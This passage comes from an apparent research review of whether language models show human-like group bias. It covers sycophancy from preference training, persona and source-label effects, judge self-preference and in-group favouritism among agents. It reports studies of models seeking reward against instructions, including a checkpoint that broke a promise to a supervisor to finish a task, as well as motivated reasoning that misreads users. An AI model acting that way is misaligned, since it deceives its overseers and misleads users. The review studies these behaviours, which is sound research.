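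The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified whatever the training had rewarded, usually on the grounds that it was good for the user. They called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after Kunda's work on people. Unlike the people Kunda describes, who often give up a conclusion they can't support, the model sometimes misread the user's situation to make its justification work.

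Williams and colleagues based this finding on reading examples, and they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) later found a similar pattern without simulated users' ratings. When a model's instructions conflicted with what the training rewarded, its written reasoning shifted from genuine to motivated during reinforcement learning on five tasks. An evaluator model judged the reasoning, so its judgements share some of the weaknesses of Fu and colleagues' scores.

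OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that blame such failures on giving too much weight to short-term approval. Users may not correct this incentive. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Following the grader

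A model may agree with people because training strengthened that habit. Or it may have learned to work out what earns approval, in which case its behaviour should change when its beliefs about approval change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, its beliefs about the grader are affecting its behavior. The grader and users need to have different preferences in the documents because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

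The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other, with no grader involved. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

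The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other has learned the reverse. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

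This is better evidence of something like a motive than any test of sycophancy, because the same model did opposite things depending on what it believed would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better, and found that this didn't adequately explain the change. But their method can't distinguish pursuing reward for its own sake from pursuing it as a means to something else. The reward also came from an automated system for scoring code rather than from a person or a group, so a model could learn to track what the grader rewards without caring about human approval.

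### Agreement without hostility

Human partisans often agree with their own side and are hostile to the other. Training on approval might produce the agreement without the hostility, because raters can reward an assistant for agreeing with them and penalise it for being rude. In Hu and colleagues' study, preference-trained models were less hostile to "them" than their base models were.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a separation in 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier, scoring each comment's politics by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used its phrases. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was roughly large enough to move a typical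 comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity declined slightly in both groups.

The researchers then looked at comments that a language model had probably helped write. These replies leaned further towards the politics of the post they answered than their writers usually did. Liberals wrote more liberal replies than usual to other liberals, and more conservative ones to conservatives. Most of the reinforcement came from people replying to their own side.

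So the models appear to have echoed whatever text they were replying to, whereas a loyal partisan would contradict an opponent. If the models had instead kept their users' opinions and removed only the hostility, a liberal's replies to conservatives would have been more polite but just as liberal.

The evidence that models caused this is indirect. The researchers classed as model-assisted the 30% of comments that a detection program rated least human, but people surely wrote some of those without a model. They used several checks to rule out the 2022 midterm elections as the explanation for the polarisation. Hostility also fell in comments that the program classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adapted to a more polite forum, but something else about that winter could have calmed them. The study measures what people posted, which may not be what they believed.

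### Approval compared with belonging

Preference training resembles one account of how people acquire their group's beliefs. In Van Bavel and Pereira's model, people try out a belief, notice how others respond and adjust. During preference training, a language model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and training adjusts the model based on the score. In both cases, the habit can persist after the reward stops. Cohen's students followed their party even when they sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes. Similarly, an assistant keeps agreeing with users who will never rate its answers.

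Models also seem to disagree less in situations where a person might hold back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, when given no user profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. However, the grading model had information about how open each user was meant to be, which may have affected some of its judgements.

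The woman at the shooting club can lose her friends tomorrow, so she has a continuing reason to care what they think. An assistant in an ordinary conversation gains nothing by agreeing with her. If it does agree, that may be because people it will never encounter again approved of other answers months earlier, during training.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what earns approval on average. If half of the raters are Democrats and half are Republicans, a consistently Democratic reading of the handgun table gains no approval overall. Agreeing with the user can still earn approval if raters judge answers from the user's point of view. Training on approval from a mixed set of raters should therefore produce sycophancy more readily than party loyalty.

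The comparison is weakest on membership. To stay in the club, the woman has to defend its position to outsiders, including a cousin who supports the ban. The club might drop her if it found out that she had agreed with it on Friday and with her cousin on Saturday. A sycophantic assistant changes sides in the same way. Training on approval can teach it to do so and doesn't discourage the inconsistency, because a rater normally sees one conversation at a time.

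Different training could make the incentive to win approval more like the incentive to belong to a group. Williams and colleagues expect the problems they found to get worse if companies train a separate version of a model for each user. If the shooting club trained a shared version on its members' ratings, those ratings would consistently favour the club's interpretation of the evidence. The model might then give that interpretation to the cousin too, even though it would displease him.

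## Do models bend evidence towards a group's conclusion?

Researchers can look for group-motivated reasoning in a model by giving it the experiments that found it in people. Pate and colleagues did this with four studies of American political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016, which together had 8,558 human participants. In one of them, people read about a 2007 energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some learned that their own party backed the law, and others that the opposing party did. The experimenters encouraged a directional goal in some people by telling them they would later have to justify their choice of party, and an accuracy goal in others by telling them they would have to justify their opinion of the law. People who expected to defend their party moved towards its position. The other three studies asked about fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling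 and immigration, and tax cuts and education.

Pate and colleagues gave the same material to ten models from five companies, without assigning them a persona. They checked whether each model's average support rose and fell across the versions of a study as people's had. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of versions that the model and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

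Ten models and four studies make 40 comparisons, but 18 failed because the model left too many questions unanswered. Among the other 22, the highest tau was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, meaning about three pairs in four were in the same order. Only three of the 22 were significantly above zero, and five were negative.

The missing answers were spread unevenly. Some models replied that an AI has no opinions on such matters, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few answers in all four studies. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only in the versions that asked it to justify its party affiliation. Not answering is sensible for a model with no party, but those are the versions in which a directional goal should have appeared.

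### Why a null result is not surprising

Both rival predictions imply little effect here. Telling a Republican that she will have to defend being a Republican reminds her of a loyalty she already had, but a model with no persona has no such loyalty. If the bias depends on social incentives, the model should not show it. If models learn the bias from text, they learn how both Democrats and Republicans respond, and nothing in the prompt indicates which to imitate. Comparing the models with Democrats, as Pate and colleagues did, only partly solves this, because a left-leaning slant is a weak substitute for belonging to a party.

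Tau also mixes the effect of motives with that of everything else that changed between versions. For instance, the study of drilling and immigration varied the strength of the arguments, and most models did not reliably rate the strong arguments above the weak ones. A model could therefore fail to match people because it judged arguments poorly, whatever its motives.

The study of taxes and education allows a cleaner comparison because the arguments on each subject stayed the same and only the cues around them changed, such as which party backed the policy. People's ratings of the arguments still followed their support for the policy very closely, with a tau of 0.90. Pate and colleagues treat this as a standard of consistency that the models, at 0.19 to 0.66, failed to reach. But people who judge an argument by its conclusion would also produce a high tau, so the models may have been less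 consistent than people partly because they were less biased.

Pate and colleagues use "base LLMs" to mean models without a persona, not models that have had only pretraining. All ten models they tested had been post-trained as assistants, so the study can't show whether pretraining leaves a habit of partisan reasoning that post-training hides.

The models came no closer to people in two further checks. In the first, five models gave their reasons before answering. They declined to answer less often, but their answers matched people's no better, and Gemini 2.0 Flash moved in the opposite direction to people on drilling and immigration, with a tau of −0.41. In the second, some models received personas with the same mix of ages, races, incomes and parties as the original participants in the fracking and nanotube study, but every tau was below 0.24.

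The second check is limited as a test of group-motivated reasoning, even though the models now had a party. Its texts cast doubt on the science of a technology without linking either party to a conclusion, so a Republican persona had no Republican answer to defend. Pate and colleagues also averaged across all the personas, so any opposite shifts by Democratic and Republican personas would have cancelled out.

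Models without a persona also show little sign of wishful thinking, a simpler kind of directional reasoning in which people tend to overestimate the chance of what they hope for. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested for it with questions about probability games, natural disasters and sport. Only two models showed it, and only when playing a character in a sports scenario. In logical problems, it appeared only after the researchers prompted the models to be hopeful.

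### Wrong answers from similar peers

Models respond much more like partisans when the prompt assigns them a persona. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Qwen3-8B with one-sentence personas on multiple-choice questions from standard tests. In one illustration, the model plays a 35-year-old software engineer who values logic and evidence. It answers a question alone, sees the answers of a data scientist and an artist who prefers intuition, and answers again. The two peers give no reasons for their answers.

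To create the peers, the researchers had a language model rewrite each persona at six levels of similarity, from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1). They treated the three most similar versions as the in-group and the other three as the out-group. They then defined two deviation rates, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own:

D_in = P(final answer is the similar peer's | the similar peer is wrong)

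D_out = P(final answer is the dissimilar peer's | the dissimilar peer is wrong).

The Tribe Coefficient is the difference D_in − D_out. It is zero if the model is equally likely to adopt a wrong answer from either peer.

In the simplest case, with one peer, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer to difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time. The difference, 7.5 percentage points, is the Tribe Coefficient. Most of the effect did not depend on similarity, since GPT-4o often adopted a wrong answer that a character unlike its own had asserted without support. Qwen3-8B adopted the wrong answer most of the time from either kind of peer, at rates of 75.5% for similar peers and 72.6% for dissimilar ones.

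Similarity mattered more when two peers disagreed. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the same questions. The first column is the similar peer's level of similarity minus the dissimilar peer's, and the last three give the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Difference in similarity | Tribe Coefficient, both peers wrong | Correct, both peers wrong | Correct, only dissimilar peer right | Correct, only similar peer right |
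|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 60.5 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| 0.6 | 12.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 80.8 |
| 0.8 | 17.6 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 82.9 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |

In the last row, a correct answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 points, while one from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. DeepSeek-V3 did not benefit from the dissimilar peer in this condition. It was right 60.2% of the time when that peer was right and 61.5% when neither peer was. The general pattern held on the other tests, though some results were erratic. For example, on one test DeepSeek-V3's coefficient was −12.7 at the smallest difference in similarity.

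Lei and colleagues then hid the peers' descriptions and called the peers "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2". The Tribe Coefficient fell close to zero, so the descriptions caused the gap.

They also tried three remedies with GPT-4o. A short identity-blind instruction reduced the gap most. It told the model that it was playing a character but had to remain objective about facts, whoever stated them. In a longer procedure, the model listed reasons why each peer might be wrong and then why each might be right. In another, it imagined the views of a neutral logician and a sceptic. Both reduced the gap, but by less.

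### Loyalty or playing a part?

The model might be favouring peers who resemble its assigned persona, or it might be following the prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of a particular software engineer and includes the answer chosen by someone with almost the same description. If the model is predicting what this engineer would answer, that person's choice is strong evidence. This would explain why the effect is strongest when the two descriptions nearly match and disappears when the peers are anonymous.

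The descriptions also imply different levels of competence. A data scientist is a better guide to a technical question than an artist who distrusts analysis. Competence can't be the whole explanation, because then a model playing the artist should trust the data scientist more. But Lei and colleagues do not break down their results by the personas' expertise, so it is hard to tell how much competence contributes.

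Their result on difficulty is similarly ambiguous. Across 57 subjects, the Tribe Coefficient was larger where GPT-4o was less accurate on its own, with a correlation of −0.70. They conclude that the model falls back on identity when a task is hard. However, when accuracy is low, a larger share of correct answers are lucky guesses, and a reasoner who only wants the truth should give up a guess easily. Such a reasoner might also trust whoever seems most like itself if it has no better way to decide whom to trust.

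The success of the identity-blind instruction fits the idea that the model is playing a role better than the idea that it is loyal to a group. The instruction changes the role by telling the model that its character's background should not affect its judgement of facts. A person who wanted to belong to a group would be unlikely to stop wanting that when asked, and even paying people for accuracy removed only about a third of the partisan gap in most experiments. The result also fits Soffer and colleagues' guess that a statistical habit is easier to override than an evolved drive.

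But some persona effects are persistent, including ones that clearly don't come from loyalty. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, and tested it on 24 sets of questions. The model scored 27% lower on ethics as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. It declined one chemistry question, saying that as a supporter of the president it was "not well-versed" in transition metals. On a set of college mathematics questions that it attempted in both roles, its accuracy was 39% lower as a Trump supporter.

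No answer to a college mathematics question helps the Democrats or the Republicans. A motivated partisan should reason worse only when the correct answer is bad for the party, and participants in the handgun study did reason normally about the skin-cream table. A model that does worse at everything is acting out a stereotype of the group. One of the prompts included an instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona. Instructing the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little effect in the cases Gupta and colleagues tried, so a bias that persists despite such an instruction isn't proof of a motive.

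Partisan personas also change how models respond to manipulative language. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The messages were tweets about the war in Ukraine and passages from news articles. Half used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The table gives average scores from the researchers' statistical model.

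| Messages | Left-leaning persona | Right-leaning persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without these techniques | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
| Tweets with these techniques | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.02 |
| News without these techniques | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.24 |
| News with these techniques | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.52 |

A "typical social media user" persona with no stated politics rated ordinary tweets 2.92 and manipulative ones 2.10, a gap of 0.82 points. The left-leaning persona had a slightly larger gap of 0.94 points, while the right-leaning persona did not rate manipulative tweets lower than ordinary ones.

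The design can't establish that the models are reproducing partisans' tendency to excuse their own side's bad arguments, though the result looks like that. The manipulative tweets were a separate set from the ordinary ones and may also have differed in their politics. The models may also associate right-wing users with loaded language, whichever side it serves. And the models were asked what a right-leaning user would endorse, so a high score is correct if real right-leaning users would endorse those tweets. Antelmi and colleagues describe the ratings as a way to compare models and make no claim about persuasion or changes of belief.

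Group loyalty in people may be more like role-play than it seems. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats human identity-protective cognition as a kind of pattern completion. In its account of the handgun experiment, a supporter of gun control starts reasoning from a political identity and a belief that gun control works. A table that contradicts this belief looks like a mistake, so the person keeps reasoning until they find one. An unspoken norm about what such a person concludes guides this process. A model with a persona could complete the same pattern. But the paper illustrates its theory with an imagined participant, and doesn't show that either people or models reason like this. It also leaves out why the norm has power over a person, which may well be that friends enforce it.

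### Changing only the name on the text

Experimenters can avoid much of the role-play problem by giving the model no character and changing only the stated source of a text, much as Cohen changed the party behind a welfare policy. (A label on the user is another matter. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models' answers swung by 28 to 62 percentage points when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.)

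The largest such experiment is in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, wrote 4,800 statements on 24 subjects such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The statement had no source in one rating and a different source in each of the other nine, such as "a person", "a person from China" or one of the models.

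When no source was given, the models mostly agreed with the statements and with one another, at over 90% on average. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China".

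Loyalty to China doesn't seem to explain DeepSeek Reasoner's lower score for a Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence. A loyal partisan might be generous to Chinese authors in general but hard on this one as a traitor. Such a partisan would also object to the same statement from a stranger, though, and DeepSeek Reasoner gave the stranger 85%. In its reasoning, the model noted that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 responded in the same way to an American. It gave a case for universal public health care 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't fit the American system.

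In these examples, the models seem to have judged whether the statement suited its author rather than whether it was right. Germani and Spitale therefore call the bias procedural and contrast it with human biases rooted in group identity. They picked the most striking cases as examples, and average effects were much smaller outside international relations.

One of Germani and Spitale's examples is harder to explain this way. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 50% when no source was named, but 0% when told that it had written the statement itself. In its reasoning, it weighed the quality of the argument against the Chinese government's position. The model may have inferred what a Chinese model is supposed to say, or post-training may have taught it to follow the official line. Germani and Spitale consider both kinds of explanation, and neither requires the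 model to care about China.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that models used as judges most favoured answers attributed to an expert, then those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown author, in that order. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the source, much as Cohen's students played down the party's influence on them.

### Does a model favour its own side?

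Two experiments on newer models come closer to giving the judge a side of its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 to serve as ingredients for a story. The models wrote no text, so a judge could not recognise or prefer its own style. The judges rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

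When the selections had no labels, the judges appeared to favour their own. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the selections' quality and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or "another language model".

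| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points, and all ten judges gave higher average scores to selections with that label. The real author made almost no difference. Of the source-label results, this one looks most like the human experiments with invented groups, because the label alone changed the judgement of the same content.

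The judges' preference for their own work isn't the same as a preference for their group. A person who defends an essay because she wrote it need not care about other essayists. The judges marked down work by "another language model", although other language models are the most obvious candidates for a model's in-group. The preference could also come from text in which people write more warmly about their own work than about other people's.

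If models were loyal to their maker, they should favour work from the same family even without the word "your". *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The models scored the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four without AI and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in total.

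Gemini scored documents 0.05 points higher on average when the filename named its own model family instead of a rival, while GPT scored them 0.04 points lower and Claude 0.10 points lower. Claude scored documents with a rival's name 0.28 points higher than the same documents with a neutral filename. Effects were larger in some single documents, and Claude's changed direction between documents, which steady loyalty would not explain. Claude gave an exam answer 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less.

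In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts that the three model families had written. When the filenames were neutral, GPT and Gemini scored their own family's texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. No label identified the author, so GPT and Gemini may simply have favoured writing that resembled their own. Labelling a judge's own texts with the correct family name, instead of a rival's, raised Gemini's scores by another 0.16 points and GPT's and Claude's by 0.02 each, though Claude's increase could be chance. All three judges also scored texts with a human name slightly higher than texts with a model's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, which means they favoured the out-group if the relevant group is AI systems.

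## Do model agents placed in groups become loyal to them?

People usually become loyal to a group by spending time in it, and asking a model a single question can't recreate that. Some researchers therefore run many copies of a model as agents. Each agent acts repeatedly and receives a record of what has happened so far. The researchers divide the agents into groups with meaningless names, much as Tajfel did with the Bristol schoolboys.

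Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns, with half the agents in a group called "Kappa" and half in "Tilon". On each turn, an agent met a random partner and chose an action, such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it. Each action raised or lowered the agents' trust in each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompts hid the group names, agents trusted both groups equally. When the prompts showed them, agents from all six small models came to trust their own group more than the other, by 0.014 to 0.100 on average. They mostly gave their own group more compliments and treated the other group neutrally, and they didn't criticise or gossip more than when the names were hidden.

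Lee concludes that models absorb the dynamics of group identity from human text and show them once group membership is visible. But by turn 500, an agent has seen the labels hundreds of times and has a long record of who treated it well, so its favouritism could come from either. An agent also lost nothing by giving a compliment, so the experiment can't show whether it would give anything up for its group.

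### Separating the label from the history

Chen (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log shows the agent what it gave, what it received and which group everyone belongs to. Each agent then makes a series of choices between two candidates, without remembering the earlier ones. Chen compares pairs of choices that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent sees the log or the labels. The study covers fifteen OpenAI models, and Chen repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

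Favouritism, F, is the number of points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the number given to the other candidate. The two main quantities are

label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history).

In one version of the task, agents had to give away all ten points. Chen says every published minimal-group experiment on models had this requirement. GPT-5.6 Terra's label effect was 9.57 points, so a meaningless name was enough for it to give its own group nearly everything. Its history effect was only 0.43 points, because there was almost no room for favouritism to grow.

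In the other version, where agents could keep points for themselves, Terra's label effect fell to 2.25 and its history effect rose to 7.75. An agent with neither labels nor history has no reason to favour anyone, so F should start near zero. The two effects add up to 10, so after ten rounds Terra gave all its points to its own group's candidate and kept none.

Most of the other models showed the same pattern. All twelve OpenAI models that had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free lost about 2 to 7 points of it when giving had a cost. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 models. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of choices that gave one candidate all ten points fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen argues that free giving encourages the model to act out its group membership, which resembles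 the role-playing that makes persona experiments hard to interpret.

Part of the fall in the label effect occurs because models without a history kept more points, which left fewer for favouring their group. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, and an agent that keeps seven can't favour its group by more than three. With a history, all but two models kept at most 2.8. The history effect therefore reflects greater generosity as well as greater partiality.

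### Doing as the group does

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what the agents learned from the history. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split the points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, the groups generally favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always given the agent 0 to 2 points, while the candidate from the other group had given it 8 to 10. The table shows average favouritism for some of the models when agents could keep points.

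| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
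| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Terra favoured its own group by almost 9 points after seeing each group favour itself, and favoured the other group by 9 after seeing its own group favour the other. All 18 models favoured the other group in this second condition. An agent with a fixed loyalty to Blue should not give nearly everything to Gold because other Blues did. The reversal also makes it unlikely that the models are repeating what they have read about Tajfel's experiments, in which the boys favoured their own group.

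Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. They use the group label to decide which strangers to apply it to. The more capable models drop the group pattern when they know how an individual has behaved, but GPT-4.1 mini still favoured a stingy member of its own group over a generous outsider.

Two other tests support this account. In the first, Chen introduced two newcomers who had labels but had never played. Most models favoured the newcomer from their own group, so they weren't only repaying agents who had been kind to them. In the second, Chen hid the labels and renamed the familiar candidates but left the log unchanged. Favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When Chen hid only the labels, agents kept favouring their group because they recognised the candidates, rather than out of a lasting attachment.

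GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds. This doesn't show that it lacked group bias, because every Astra agent had opened the game by sharing evenly, so the log it saw was one of equal sharing. When Chen showed Astra an invented log of agents favouring their own groups, its favouritism was 5.61. It was 4.96 when Chen showed it only the other agents' choices from that log, and 0.23 with only the choices attributed to Astra itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

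Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, hardly favoured its own group even after seeing both groups favour themselves, but it did give more to the other group when its own group had done so. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. This reluctance could come from training, but the experiments used finished models, so they can't show where it came from.

### Betrayal, shame and leaving

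Some of Chen's results look more like attachment. In one experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Chen then asked how strongly the agent identified with each group. In all 15 OpenAI models, the agent's answers changed from favouring its own group to favouring the other. In 12 of those models, agents also gave far fewer points to members of their own group who had not targeted them. They mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other group.

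When there was a neutral third group, Chen let the agents give up three of their ten points to leave. In 14 of the 15 models, 92% to 100% of betrayed agents left, while in 13 models no agent left if nothing had happened to it.

Agents also paid to leave when the other group was the aggressor. GPT-4.1 agents never said they would leave in this situation, but all of them paid to leave when offered the chance. In all the models, most agents that left joined the neutral group. Leaving under these conditions is poor evidence of loyalty, because a loyal member would have more reason to stay when outsiders attack.

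Chen also tested what restores the relationship after a betrayal. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nobody had done anything about it, 6.1 if the culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. Chen argues that conformity explains this order, because a reprimand shows the agent what the group stands for. But a reprimand also shows that most of the group is on the agent's side, which would matter just as much to someone who wanted to belong.

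Agents showed something like shame when a member of their group was caught cheating. The most advanced models' pride ratings for the group fell from 3.0, the top of the scale, to about 0.2. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. The Claude models varied much more, with 100% of Haiku 4.5 agents, 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents doing so. The cheater usually received no points afterwards, but the agents treated the rest of the group about as well as before. Chen interprets this as a change in the cheater's reputation but not in the group's norm.

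Chen also predicted from the conformity account that if a member won a prize and shared it, agents would become more generous to the whole group, since sharing would add to what they had seen the group do. Sharing the prize had almost no effect, except in the two smallest models. Chen's explanation is that agents learn a norm from repeated behaviour rather than from one act. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

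In another experiment, Chen gave some groups more wealth than others and offered every agent a free move to another group. Agents running on eight of the OpenAI models never accepted, and those running on six more accepted at most 10% of the time. Agents in poor groups usually explained their refusals by saying that the other members had returned their support. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents changed their decision, compared with at most 3% of agents running on six other models, including Terra.

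The agents' choices after changing groups are evidence against loyalty, even though staying in a poor group when a rich one is open looks loyal. Chen wrote continuations of the log in which the agents had moved, then had them choose between two strangers. Agents in 14 of the 15 models favoured the one from their new group. Terra did so by 9.8 points, although its answers usually still stated a preference for its old group. A loyal person who had moved might also say they preferred their old group, but would not normally favour just any member of the new group over a member of the old one.

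### What the reversal leaves open

The size of these effects depends on how the prompt describes the task. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10 and GPT-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. In nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for those nine. Giving points away is also a rather artificial sacrifice, since an agent can't use the points it keeps outside the game.

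A more basic problem is that people who want to belong also conform. If the woman at the shooting club made new friends who supported the handgun ban, her opinion might reverse to match theirs, as Terra's favouritism did. Chen's results therefore count strongly against a fixed preference for one's own side, but less against a wish to be accepted by it. Varying whether the group can see the agent's choice could help separate this wish from learned norms. A wish for acceptance should matter more when the group is watching, whereas an agent that has only learned the group's norms should behave the same in private.

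Chen's experiments also don't show that the agents differ from people in this respect, because human favouritism may follow norms as well. One of Tajfel's Bristol schoolboys might have favoured his group because his school had taught him to back his own side, and he might have shared evenly at a school where everyone else did. Nobody gave the boys ten rounds of contrary examples, so their favouritism doesn't prove they had a fixed loyalty either.

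People do seem to conform selectively, more to their own group than to other groups. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Dominic Abrams and others tested how often people would repeat an obviously wrong answer given by others. They did so 32% of the time when the others belonged to no particular group, 58% when the others belonged to their own group, and 8% when the others belonged to a different group. If a model conforms as selectively, then seeing others' behaviour can't fully explain why it copies them.

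### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini would treat AI systems as their own group and people as the out-group. Each agent played a student and allocated points to two other students by choosing one of 13 columns of payoffs. Low-numbered columns favoured the first student, high-numbered ones favoured the second, and column 7 treated them equally. In the harshest of the three sets of payoffs, column 7 gave both students nothing, while column 5 gave the first student 4 points and took 5 from the second.

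When all the students were agents and the two recipients came from the same group, the average choice was between 6.5 and 6.9. When the first recipient belonged to the agent's group and the second did not, the averages for the three sets of payoffs were 4.67, 4.17 and 2.84. The agents favoured their group least when doing so reduced the other student's payoff most. One agent said it chose column 1 to support its own group member "the most".

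The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The averages were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, close to those for two recipients from the same group. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses the bias as long as an agent believes the humans are real. A small bias returned when they wrote in the agents' profiles that the "humans" were simulated.

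So these agents treated the groups differently, but by default they didn't do this when the other group was human. The study used a single older model, and its agents couldn't keep any points. Chen's results suggest that being unable to keep points would exaggerate the effect of a label, but not that it would eliminate the effect when the other group is human.

### Model families as factions

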